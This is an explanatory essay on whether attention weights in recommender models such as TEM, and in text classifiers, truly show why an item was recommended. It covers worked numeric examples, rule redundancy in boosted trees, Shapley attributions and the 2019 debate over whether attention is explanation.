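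Recommenders that use reviews also provide indirect evidence. In *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, Sachdeva and McAuley (2020) tested several of them, including NARRE (Chen et al., 2018), which uses attention to pick out whole reviews. They replaced a random portion of the reviews with empty text, trained each model on the rest and measured the error of its predicted ratings. Two models that relied on reviews alone got much worse, but NARRE was relatively unaffected. They suspect this is because NARRE, like matrix factorization, also learns a baseline and separate adjustments for each user and item, which don't depend on any review.

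Their other results fit this suspicion. They tested a model that has only the baseline and the adjustments, so it can't match users to items. On Amazon clothing reviews, limited to users and items with at least five reviews each, its mean squared error was 1.0749, slightly lower than NARRE's 1.0776. On video reviews with the same limit, NARRE did better, with 0.8895 against 0.9113. A highlighted review may therefore have most of the attention in a model whose accuracy depends little on reviews.

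Later work found similar patterns more widely. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, tested both older neural recommenders and large language models on eight datasets. Removing reviews, or shuffling them across users and items, did not consistently make predictions less accurate. *KG4RecEval* (2024) reports similar results for recommenders that use knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts about items.

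None of these experiments measures how much of the predicted score the shown features account for. A model trained without reviews can learn to compensate for their absence, so it may perform as well as a model that uses reviews heavily. The experiments do undermine the assumption that the input a site can show users must be what makes its recommendations good.

### What an honest display would report

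Tao and colleagues argue that explanations should mainly help people make informed decisions, not persuade them, since users who accept a recommendation and then find it inferior will quickly lose trust. To help people decide, an explanation should also show the part of the predicted score that the shown features don't account for.

Signed amounts are better for this than percentages, because they add up to the score and don't require anyone to choose a definition of coverage. For item A and the first user, a complete account would be:

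| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rule of leaf 1 | −0.30 |
| Rule of leaf 2 | +0.60 |
| All other rules that apply | +0.40 |
| Single attributes of the user and the item | +0.30 |
| Patterns in past visits, with no description in terms of attributes | +1.40 |
| Baseline for all items | −1.20 |
| Score | 1.20 |

In a real TEM, the line for the other rules would combine nearly 500 rules. There should also be a note that the amounts for the rules depend on weights computed partly from past visits. A second column could show the difference from the next item on the list.

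Few travellers would want to read such a table, but a site could put its main content into words:

> We placed A above B mainly because of patterns in what you and other people have visited. We cannot describe these patterns in terms of your profile. The facts in your profile, as we weighted them for you, slightly favour B.

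## Does the highest attention weight mark the largest contribution?

In the account of item A's score above, leaf 1 gets 0.6 of the attention, more than the other two leaves together, but it lowers the score by 0.30. TEM would still show leaf 1's rule first, as the main reason for recommending A.

The leaf with the highest attention weight may not contribute the most, because a leaf's contribution has two factors, its weight and its output value, and an explanation by highest attention ignores the output value. The leaves here rank 1, 2, 3 by weight but 2, 3, 1 by contribution.

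The weight is still informative. If leaf 1 were removed and softmax divided its attention among the others, the cross-feature term would rise from 0.70 to 2.50. Removing leaf 2 instead would lower the term to 0.14, and removing leaf 3 would lower it to 0.33. Leaf 1 therefore has the largest effect on A's score, but that effect is negative. It could reasonably come first in a list of influential rules, but it is not a reason for the recommendation.

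### Different weights, same contributions

The same three contributions can come from quite different weights:

| Leaf | Contribution | Original weight | Original output value | Alternative weight | Alternative output value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both versions give item A the same score, but the alternative would put the rule of leaf 3 at the top of the explanation. Any positive weights that add up to 1 can produce the same score, because dividing each contribution by its new weight gives the output value that keeps the contribution unchanged.

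The alternative output values work for one user and one item, but TEM uses the same output value for a leaf in every user-item pair, so they have to work for all the other pairs too. They fail for the second user with the same profile, whose cross-feature term for item A was 2.95. That term is a weighted average of the output values, so with the alternative values it can't exceed 2.0, whatever weights the attention network gives her.

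Weights can also vary while the embeddings stay fixed. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) studies this for transformers, the networks behind most language models. It calls the attention weights for an input identifiable if the output of the attention step determines them uniquely. They are not identifiable when there are more weights than independent directions among the lists they multiply. TEM far exceeds this limit, with 500 weights per pair and embeddings of only 20 entries. Keeping the combined list e unchanged imposes 20 conditions, and making the weights add up to 1 imposes one more, which leaves at least 479 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the score. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) stresses that this is a practical problem for long inputs and proposes a procedure that picks a single set of weights for each output.

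These results also concern one input at a time. The weights may have much less freedom when a model's outputs must stay the same across many inputs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, consider models that add up the outputs of several softmax attention units. They prove that if two such models give the same output for every possible input of length three, they have the same units, after merging units with identical weights and dropping those that cancel out. For these models, matching outputs on enough inputs therefore fixes the attention weights.

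The theorem doesn't settle the question for TEM, whose attention network has a different form. It also requires exact agreement on all possible inputs, whereas a recommender only scores the users and items in its database. To test whether a trained TEM has a near-equivalent with different top rules, one could train the model several times from different random starting values, keep the versions whose predictions nearly agree, and compare their explanations. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

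### Lower than what?

If the weights for each user-item pair add up to 1, we can show without an experiment that different leaf output values can produce the same scores. Suppose we add 1 to every leaf's output value and subtract 1 from the intercept. The cross-feature term rises by exactly 1 for every user and item, so all scores stay the same. But leaf 1's output value changes from −0.5 to 0.5 and its contribution from −0.30 to +0.30, so it now appears to raise item A's score.

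TEM can make this change without altering any attention weight by adding the same list of numbers d, with r₂ · d = 1, to every leaf embedding. This shifts the attention network's input by a constant amount, which the network's constants c can cancel. Training will produce one of these versions, perhaps because a penalty on large numbers favours it, but the choice does not depend on what travellers like.

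A larger shift changes the ranking too. If we add 10 to every output value, the contributions become 5.7, 3.6 and 1.4, in the same order as the weights. The feature with the highest weight now makes the largest contribution, although the model's predictions are the same as before.

So it is better to compare a leaf with the other rules that apply than to ask only whether its contribution is above or below zero. Leaf 1's original output value of −0.5 is 1.2 below the weighted average of 0.70, and it stays 1.2 below the average after any such shift. Removing the leaf raises the score by 1.80 in every version. In this sense, leaf 1 counts against item A.

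### Weights and contributions in trained models

Wang and colleagues compared weights with contributions in the two heat maps they found "generally consistent". These maps provide even less evidence than their 25 cells suggest. Since each rule has one output value for all attractions, each column of the contribution map is the matching column of the weight map multiplied by that value. If the value is positive, the two columns must show the same pattern, whatever the model has learned. The comparison therefore tests only five output values, out of as many as 32,000.

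Some of the cells probably add nothing. One of the five rules requires the tags "Royal Opera House" and "Interval Drinks", which the London Eye presumably lacks, and a rule that doesn't apply has neither a weight nor a contribution. The remaining agreement would be unsurprising if the five output values were positive and of similar size. This pattern could be a real property of the model, or the result of a large amount common to all leaves, as in the example with 10.

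How much the second factor matters in practice varies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured it in BERT, a language model, by the length of the vector (list of numbers) that each weight multiplies. Within an attention unit, this length typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average, so for most words the weight was a fair guide to the size of the product. The exception was the marker that separates two passages of text, which got very large weights but contributed little, because the higher its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not smaller weights. But a length is never negative, so this method can't show whether a word pushed the output up or down.

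The attentional factorization machine allows a more direct check for a recommender. The case table of Xiao and colleagues gives both factors of each contribution, in the form weight × value:

| Example | User and film | User and tag | Film and tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 × −1.81 | 0.27 × −2.65 | 0.38 × 4.55 |
| 2 | 0.38 × −1.62 | 0.20 × −1.00 | 0.42 × 3.32 |
| 3 | 0.33 × −1.40 | 0.29 × −1.26 | 0.37 × 4.68 |

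The film-tag pair has the highest weight and the largest contribution in all three examples. The user-film pair has the second-highest weight each time, but it lowered every prediction. If a site showed the top two pairs as reasons, one of the two would be wrong. In example 1, the user-tag pair has the lowest weight but lowered the prediction more than the user-film pair did.

Even where the highest attention weight matches the largest contribution, attention is only a small part of the reason. With equal weights of 0.33, film and tag would still have contributed most in every example, because the values differ much more than the weights do. Attention did make the predictions more accurate. In example 1, it moved the prediction from 0.03 to 0.39, closer to the correct answer of 1.

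Xiao and colleagues trained the embeddings with equal weights, then froze them while training the attention network, so the network could improve a prediction only by moving weight between fixed values. Moving weight towards positive values helps when the correct answer is 1, and moving it towards negative values helps when the answer is −1, meaning that the user had not applied the tag. All three published examples have the correct answer 1, which makes a positive value at the top more likely. The table therefore can't show how often the sign is wrong in general, though this matters less because a site mostly explains items with high scores.

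In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) compared attention with contribution on a larger scale. One of their models uses attention over past interactions to predict whether a user of the music service Last.fm will interact with an item. For 128 predictions from each of three training runs, they took the five past interactions with the most attention and tried all 32 combinations of keeping and removing them. From these they computed each interaction's Shapley value, a measure of how useful it was to the prediction. The most attended interaction made the prediction worse in 43.5% of cases, and the rank correlation between attention and usefulness was only 0.09.

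Yu and Ha measured whether an interaction moved the prediction towards the truth, so their figures do not show that the top feature lowers the score in 43.5% of cases. If the user did not interact with the item, anything that raised the score counts as harmful. Suppose half of the test pairs were of this kind, and the most attended interaction raised the score every time. It would then be harmful in 50% of cases, and the correlation could be close to zero, even though the interaction never lowered the score. The results are good evidence that attention is a poor guide to what helps a model predict correctly. To find out how often the top feature lowers the score, one would have to repeat the procedure and measure changes in the score instead of accuracy.

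### Ads that a user did not click

The sign problem is most obvious when a model attends to evidence of dislike. *Deep Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents DSTN, a model that predicts ad clicks and was deployed in the Chinese search engine Shenma. DSTN attends to ads the user recently clicked, ads the user saw but did not click, and ads higher up on the same page.

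Their case studies use data from the Russian classifieds site Avito. In one, the ad to predict was for a selfie stick with a remote control, and the user had clicked on four other ads. The weights were 0.52 for a child's car seat, 0.71 for a flash light, 0.84 for a tripod and 0.98 for another selfie stick. They rose with similarity to the predicted ad, so it seems natural to read the largest as the best reason to expect a click.

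In another case, the ad was for a Sony camera kit, and the user had ignored ads for a bicycle, a camera stick, a lens and a camera kit. Again the most similar ad got the largest weight. But here Ouyang and colleagues interpret it as evidence against a click, since a user who ignored one camera kit will probably ignore the next. An explanation by highest attention would show the ignored camera kit as the main reason for displaying the Sony ad.

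Ads on the same page got lower weights the more similar they were to the ad being scored. When that ad was for a phone, an ad for a phone lens got more than 0.8, while ads for two rival phones got about 0.6. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that rival phones distract the user and that a different product makes the phone stand out. A large weight on a clicked ad, or on a dissimilar ad on the page, would then be a reason to expect a click, while a large weight on an ignored ad would be a reason not to expect one.

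All of this is their interpretation. They did not measure whether any of these ads raised or lowered the predicted probability, and the direction is not obvious. *DualSpectralCF* (2026) tested how a recommender should use items that people disliked. On all five datasets, the recommender did best when a disliked item had no effect or counted slightly in favour of similar items. Someone who gives a horror film one star still chose to watch it. An ignored ad is weaker evidence of interest, because the user may never have looked at it, but an ignored ad for a camera kit could still suggest that the user was searching for cameras.

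A model can make explicit whether a feature raises or lowers the score. *Neural News Recommendation with Negative Feedback* (2021) describes a model that computes one score from the articles a user read carefully and another from those the user quickly closed, multiplies each by its own learned multiplier, and adds the results. If the second multiplier is negative, resemblance to the closed articles lowers the final score. Models without such a multiplier have to be tested from outside for the direction of a feature's effect, and language-model researchers have devised a faithfulness violation test for this purpose.

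### When the model mixes features

In DSTN, an ad has no exact contribution that a site could show instead of its attention weight. The model adds up the weighted embeddings of the past ads, joins them to the embedding of the new ad and passes the result through two layers that replace negative numbers with zero. If a unit in one of these layers receives 1 from each of two clicked ads and subtracts 1.5, it outputs 0.5. Removing either ad would make the output 0, so each ad seems responsible for the whole 0.5. Shapley values can divide the credit, but they take extra computation. Yu and Ha needed 32 combinations for five items, and DSTN's maximum of 15 past and neighbouring ads would need 32,768.

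Fi-GNN, another model for predicting ad clicks, looks more promising at first. Li, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Fi-GNN*, represent each field of the data, such as the hour or the category of the app, as a node in a network. The final prediction is a sum over the nodes, each with a weight and a score of its own:

prediction = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₘyₘ

The products aᵢyᵢ are exact contributions, but each one reflects more than a single field. Before the model computes them, every node receives information from all the others, first through an attention layer and then through two or three rounds of exchange. The product for the hour may therefore depend heavily on the app or the website.

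Li and colleagues' heat maps show only the weights, not the products. In one of the four individual predictions shown, the probability of a click was only 0.12. Some of the highly weighted fields probably counted against a click, but the map doesn't show which. The published formulas also don't require the weights to be positive. If nothing else in the model does, reversing the sign of every aᵢ and every yᵢ would reverse the ranking of the weights without changing any prediction.

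Fi-GNN also has attention weights on the connections between nodes. These control how much information one field passes to another, and the model transforms that information several more times before it reaches the prediction. Each connection has its own transformation, a table of learned numbers that the weight multiplies. Li and colleagues found that removing the transformations hurt performance more than removing the weights. They considered this reasonable because a table of numbers can do more than a single weight.

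A product is the exact contribution of a named feature only if the model doesn't mix that feature with others before applying the weight, and afterwards only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers. The model can still compute the weights in a complicated way. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* with this in mind, to predict heart failure from records of medical visits. The usual design ran the visits through a recurrent network, which carries information from one visit to the next, and then applied attention to the mixed results. *RETAIN* uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights, which it applies to a simple embedding of each visit.

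In RETAIN, the contribution of a single diagnosis is a product that includes a positive weight for the visit and a list of multipliers between −1 and 1. The same diagnosis can therefore raise one patient's predicted risk and lower another's, which TEM's fixed output values don't allow. RETAIN was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network. But the product leaves out any effect the diagnosis has on the weights. In TEM, the product likewise leaves out the effect that attributes and past visits have on the attention.

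| Model | What the weight multiplies | Is weight times value an exact contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| TEM, average version | Embedding of a rule | Yes, for each rule |
| TEM, max version | Embedding of a rule | No, one has to trace which entries survive |
| Attentional factorization machine | Interaction of two features | Yes, for each pair |
| RETAIN | Embedding of a medical visit | Yes, for each diagnosis, with the extra multipliers |
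| Fi-GNN | Score of a node | Yes, but each node mixes all fields |
| DSTN | Embedding of another ad | No |

For the average version of TEM, ranking the rules by contribution takes one more multiplication per rule. Wang and colleagues already did this for their second heat map, so they could have chosen which rules to display in the same way. With the original output values, item A's explanation would begin with the rule of leaf 2, and the site could mention the rule of leaf 1 as a point against the item.

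## What does a shown feature combination say?

Even if a site ranked the rules by contribution, users would still have to make sense of the rules themselves. Wang and colleagues published five of TEM's rules:

| Rule | Conditions on the user | Conditions on the attraction |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | From the UK, art and architecture lover | Concerts and shows, tag "Imelda Staunton" |
| v22 | Aged 35 to 49, from the UK | Tag "Camden Town", rating 4.0 |
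| v130 | Not aged 25 to 34, female, peace and quiet seeker | Sights and landmarks, tag "Walk Around" |
| v148 | Not aged 50 to 64, not from the USA | Tag "Top Deck & Canary Wharf" |
| v336 | Aged 35 to 49, from the UK, art and architecture lover | Tags "Royal Opera House" and "Interval Drinks" |

The paper gives v130 and v148 as the top reasons for recommending the Shard. It is unclear what v148 stands for, because the paper's text matches v148 with the Camden Town tag and v22 with the Canary Wharf tag, while its list of rules swaps the two. It is also unclear whether "Top Deck & Canary Wharf" is one tag or two.

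Going by the list, v148 hardly describes the user. The data have six age bands and 126 countries, and v148's two user conditions hold for 625 of the 756 possible combinations, or 83%. A 20-year-old man from Brazil meets them just as well as the Londoner in her forties. The conditions may hold for a smaller share of actual users, since many people who review London attractions are probably American.

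Negated conditions like these arise because a test for one category, such as the USA, sends everyone else down the other branch. The tree behind v148 separated Americans from all other users because this improved its predictions at that point. The split may have helped because of something about Americans, in which case the condition has little to do with a Londoner. Similarly, v130 doesn't use the fact that she is 35 to 49, since a 70-year-old woman would also meet its age condition.

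The tags also need careful reading. The Shard is several kilometres from both Camden Town and Canary Wharf, so the tags for those places presumably record what reviewers mentioned, perhaps what they saw from the top. Other tags may nearly name the attraction. TEM's trees can't test item IDs, but with 4,635 tags for 953 attractions, a tag can probably identify an attraction almost as well as an ID. For example, v336 would be a nearly circular reason for visiting the Royal Opera House.

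### The arrow between the conditions

A leaf in TEM's trees is a set of conditions that must all hold, and it makes no difference which of them concern the user. The published list adds an arrow from the user conditions to the attraction conditions. This suggests that TEM has learned what this kind of user prefers, but the trees contain no such arrow.

Wang and colleagues write leaves as plain conjunctions when they explain their method. One example requires an expert level of at least 4 and a travel style other than "Luxury Traveler". Both conditions describe the user, so anyone who meets them matches the leaf for every restaurant, and there would be nothing to put after an arrow.

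In research on extracting rules from trees, the arrow normally connects conditions to a prediction. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) puts all the conditions on one side and the predicted class on the other. TEM's published rules have conditions on both sides and omit the leaf's output value, including its sign. This omission matters because one more condition can reverse a prediction. *Generating Explainable Rule Sets from Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming* (Takemura and Inoue, 2021) gives an example in which two conditions lead to class 1, but adding a third leads to class 0.

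Even a high visit rate among the pairs in a leaf would not show that the user conditions matter. Here are some invented rates for the conditions of v130, leaving out age and the attribute "Sights & Landmarks":

| | Places tagged "Walk Around" | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Women who seek peace and quiet | 30% | 14% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 18% |

One in five of TEM's training examples is a visit, so 30% is well above average. But everyone else visits these places even more often, so the tag would be a fair reason for the recommendation, while being a woman who seeks peace and quiet would not. Seeing this requires all four rates, and a leaf that combines the user conditions with the tag covers only one of them.

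### Leaves as corrections

In a single decision tree, a rule is sufficient for its prediction, because every case that meets the conditions gets that prediction. TEM's rules aren't sufficient, since 499 others apply at the same time. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, examined rule sets from Boomer, a library that also builds its models by boosting. On average, 99% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. Siala et al. expect this of boosting, which gains accuracy from such overlaps, but it means that a single rule can't explain a prediction.

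Each boosted tree also fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose the first tree separates only the places tagged "Walk Around" from the rest. If few users are women who seek peace and quiet, the tree will predict a visit rate of almost 40% for all the tagged places. This is too high for those women, so a second tree that picks them out gives their leaf a negative value to lower the prediction, although their visit rate for these places is above the average over all pairs in the data. The same leaf would have had a positive value in the first tree.

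TEM replaces the leaf values with new embeddings, so a leaf that corrected earlier predictions ends up in a model that no longer makes those predictions. This doesn't have to hurt accuracy, since TEM can learn to use the leaf differently. But neither the leaf's original value nor the error the tree was correcting shows whether the rule raises or lowers TEM's score.

### Conditions that do no work

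Some conditions may be unnecessary even within their own tree. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use a small textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post:

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | | | Skip |
| Short | New | | Read |
| Short | Follow-up | Known | Read |
| Short | Follow-up | Unknown | Skip |

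A short follow-up by a known author reaches the third leaf, which has three conditions. Being short and by a known author is enough for the prediction "read", because such a post would get the same prediction if it started a new thread. The path includes the thread condition only because that test is needed to sort other posts. Giving "because it is a follow-up" as a reason would be misleading. Short posts that start a new thread are predicted to be read whoever wrote them, so being a follow-up can only count against a post.

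To find such conditions, Izza and colleagues go through the features on a path one at a time. They let each feature take any value and check whether the tree could then reach a different prediction. If it could, they keep the feature in the explanation, and otherwise they drop it. The procedure took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one of the two tree learners they tested.

Redundancy appeared almost everywhere. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one learner's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one unnecessary feature. One very deep tree had a path of length 40 for which five or six features were enough. Even a tic-tac-toe tree from a tool designed to produce small, interpretable trees had a path with five conditions, only two of which were needed.

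They also proved that better training can't always prevent this. Suppose the right answer is yes whenever at least one of ten facts is true. A tree tests the facts one after another and can stop at the first true one. If only the last fact tested is true, the path contains nine negations and one positive condition, although the positive condition alone is sufficient. Even a perfectly accurate tree of the smallest possible size has this path.

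These results are for classification trees, where many leaves share the same prediction. TEM's leaves have separate embeddings, so two of them will hardly ever have exactly the same effect. Siala and colleagues therefore offer a better guide to TEM, because they also tested regression trees, which predict numbers. They distinguish two kinds of redundancy:

- A condition is locally redundant if the other conditions in its rule imply it.
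- A condition is globally redundant if nothing in its own rule implies it, but dropping it would add only cases for which other rules already make the same prediction.

With the software library scikit-learn, all 175 classification trees for which the analysis finished had global redundancy. None of the 20 regression trees did, but all 20 had local redundancy, which affected about 18% of their conditions.

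Redundancy in TEM should therefore be mainly local. A path might include the condition that a user is not 25 to 34 and later the condition that she is 35 to 49, which makes the first unnecessary. None of the five published rules contains such an obvious case, but some redundancy is visible only to someone who knows the data. If the tag "Imelda Staunton", the name of an actress, occurs only at attractions listed under "Concerts and Shows", then v1 doesn't need its second condition. Wang and colleagues could quickly check whether the tag occurs elsewhere.

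By this standard, "not from the USA" in v148 is probably not redundant, because an American would reach a leaf with a different embedding. The condition could still make almost no difference to the score.

### What would replace the leaf?

In the running example, leaf 2 contributes 0.60 to item A's score. Suppose its rule requires that the user is not from the USA. Exactly one leaf of each tree is active, so an otherwise identical user from the USA would reach another leaf of the same tree. If that leaf added 0.55, this user's score for item A would be only 0.05 lower, rather than 0.60.

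That comparison also keeps the attention weights fixed. But the replacement leaf would get its own weight, which would change the weights of the other leaves too. An output value of 1.83 gives the contribution of 0.55 at leaf 2's old weight of 0.3. If the replacement gets a weight of 0.65 instead, the result is quite different:

| Leaf | Old weight | Old contribution | New weight | New contribution |
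|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| 2, or its replacement | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.24 |

Being American would now raise the cross-feature term by 0.54, and so raise the score. An explanation would nevertheless have presented "not from the USA" as part of a reason for the recommendation. The 0.54 is the effect of only one tree, and other trees may also test the country.

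The combination that replaces the shown one depends on which condition fails. It can also depend on attributes the shown rule never mentions, because the other branch may test them. A negated condition at least gives a definite comparison, because only Americans fail "not from the USA". "From the UK" in v22 can fail in 125 ways, which may lead to several different leaves. To judge what v148 means for the Londoner, a reader would want to see the leaves that the same tree assigns to Americans and to people aged 50 to 64, but the case study doesn't show them.

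Izza and colleagues also compute contrastive explanations, each of which is a smallest set of features whose change could alter the prediction. The short follow-up by a known author has two, one consisting of the length and the other of the author, and neither includes the thread. TEM's output is a number, so a contrastive explanation would have to include an amount, as in "for an American with the same past visits, the score would be 0.05 lower".

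### Dividing the credit among the variables

A user may also want to know how much her age mattered, as opposed to her country or the attraction's tag. The Shapley value can divide a leaf's contribution among these variables. The calculation starts from a comparison case, switches the variables to their actual values one at a time, and credits each variable with the change it causes. Each variable's credit depends on the order of the switches, so it is averaged over all possible orders.

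Suppose leaf 2 has the three conditions of v148, the comparison case fails all of them, and, for now, the replacement leaves add nothing. The score doesn't change until the third condition is met, so the last variable gets the whole 0.60. Each variable comes last in two of the six orders, so it gets an average of 0.20. In general, a rule with k conditions on k different variables gives each variable a share of 1/k.

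The equal split holds only for that comparison:

| Comparison case | Age | Country | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aged 55, place without the tag | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| American aged 30, place without the tag | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| French user aged 30, place without the tag | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The last comparison, in which the tag accounts for the whole effect, is in a sense the most typical, because most users probably meet both negated conditions of v148.

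The split changes again if the tree's other leaves have different values. Suppose the tree adds 0.10 for any place without the tag, and 0.55 for a place with the tag if the user is American or aged 50 to 64. For the American aged 55, only 0.50 is now left to divide. The tag gets 0.467, and age and country get 0.017 each. The equal split would have made the user's age look about twelve times as important as it is.

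These calculations are for one leaf, but age can matter in hundreds of them. In TEM, a user-item pair follows 500 paths with up to six tests each, so it meets up to 3,000 conditions. The London data have only nine kinds of side information, so each kind would account for about 333 of those 3,000 conditions if the tests were spread evenly. They probably aren't, but one variable's effect could still be the sum of very many small amounts. If age gets 0.20 from the displayed leaf and −0.002 from each of 150 hidden leaves, its total is −0.10. The explanation would then suggest that her age raised the score when it lowered it.

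Takemura and Inoue (2021) mention that Lundberg and colleagues have adapted a method based on Shapley values to ensembles of decision trees. That adaptation relies on fixed leaf values. In TEM, one would also have to recompute the attention weights for every combination of actual and comparison values.

### Shorter sets of rules

These problems would be easier to handle with ten rules than with 32,000. Boosted trees are formally sums of if-then rules, but *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) notes that people typically don't consider them interpretable, because they have so many rules.

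*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) starts from a set of boosted trees the same size as TEM's. The set predicts household income from survey answers and accounts for 55% of the variation in new data. Ten rules extracted from it account for 50%, while a single small tree with four rules accounts for only 28%. This is the paper's opening illustration, so it may be a favourable case, but it suggests that most of the 32,000 rules add very little.

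Their method can shorten rules as well as discard them. A rule can end at any point along a path, so the method can keep the first two conditions of a path and drop the other four. It cannot select both a rule and a longer version of it from the same tree. Within a fixed budget, it looks for the rules and multipliers that minimize the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on large multipliers. The budget can limit the number of rules, or the total number of conditions if short rules matter more. On a wind dataset, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. Older methods such as RuleFit and Node Harvest keep the selected rules at full length and are practical only for trees up to about three tests deep.

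The short list is a different model from the forest, which is a bigger problem for explaining recommendations than the some accuracy it loses. *inTrees*, a method for random forests, takes the paths of the trees, removes redundant conditions and arranges the best rules in an ordered list. The first rule that applies makes the prediction alone, whereas a forest combines the predictions of all its trees. inTrees also computes the rules' predictions from the observed outcomes, not the forest's predictions. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) therefore warns that the list need not reproduce the forest's predictions. If a site ranked its items with the forest and took its reasons from the list, the reasons could be true of the data without being why an item ranked first.

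The method in Takemura and Inoue's 2024 paper comes closer to what a recommender needs. For a single prediction, it selects only from rules relevant to that case, and every selected rule exists in at least one of the trees. But Takemura and Inoue aim to mimic the model's behaviour and don't claim that the explanations are formally correct.

Having fewer rules can also make each one harder to read. Takemura and Inoue point out in the earlier paper that merging many trees into one can produce a deeper tree with more conditions. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* uses conditions that combine several variables. In its diabetes model, such conditions can represent body-mass index, which many people know, but a weighted combination of age, country and travel style would probably mean nothing to a tourist.

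For TEM, the most direct remedy would be to extract a small set of rules before training the embeddings and the attention network on them. The model would then use this short list to rank items, and an explanation with three rules could cover a large part of the cross-feature term. Wang and colleagues don't report such an experiment. They did vary the number of trees, and the log loss was lowest with 500 trees in London and 400 in New York. But the smallest number they tried was 100, so it is unknown how much accuracy TEM would lose with ten well-chosen rules.

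## What did the dispute over attention in language models establish?

The third doubt is whether predictions depend most on the features with the largest weights, and better ways to rank and shorten TEM's rules would not settle it. Language researchers were the first to argue about this, beginning in 2019. They mostly studied text classifiers. For example, such a model gives each word of a film review an attention weight and uses the weighted sum of the words' representations to predict whether the review is positive.

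### The first tests

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. In a recurrent network, which mixes information from the whole text into each word's representation before applying attention, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the mixing caused the lower correlations. A heat map shows a weight over one word,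 but the weight applies to a representation that every word may have influenced.

In the simpler network, attention weights and gradients agree partly because of how the gradients were calculated. The attention weights were held fixed, so a word's gradient is its weight times a second factor, and the gradient and weight will correlate unless that factor varies a lot. The gradients were also absolute values, so the correlations can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

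"Attention is not Explanation" tested the second property by shuffling the weights at random, and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative review, the model's prediction was 0.01 whether the weights highlighted "waste" or "was", and shuffling them typically changed it by only 0.006. But when the model predicted diabetes from a hospital summary, shuffling often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

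In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the representations that matter to the rest of the model, whatever words those representations came from. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In a model that attends to sentences, zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of the test cases, depending on the dataset, neither changed the class. This is weak evidence against the claim, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

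Their second test deals with this by removing items from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changes. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked items by attention weight and by gradient, which is how fast the model's decision changes with each weight. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without mixing, the class changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Ranking by weight multiplied by gradient was often better still.

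### Could a trained model have produced the other weights?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, separately for each text, without changing the network that computes them. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number, so unsurprisingly another set of weights could give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a serious alternative should come from one trained model that gives different weights across the whole dataset.

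They trained such models by rewarding different weights and penalizing different predictions. They also trained models with equal weights on all words, to see whether attention was needed at all. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1:

| Task | Original model | Equal weights | Trained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital summaries | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Type of anemia in hospital summaries | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
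| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |

So alternative attention weights exist, although they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had constructed by hand. On two other datasets, both of news texts, equal weights lowered performance by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

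The best evidence from attention's defenders comes from giving the weights to a simpler model that sees each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a trained alternative. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this reflects the texts as much as the model. The recurrent network behind the alternative may have moved the useful information to other words, in which case its odd-looking weights could accurately show where that network finds it.

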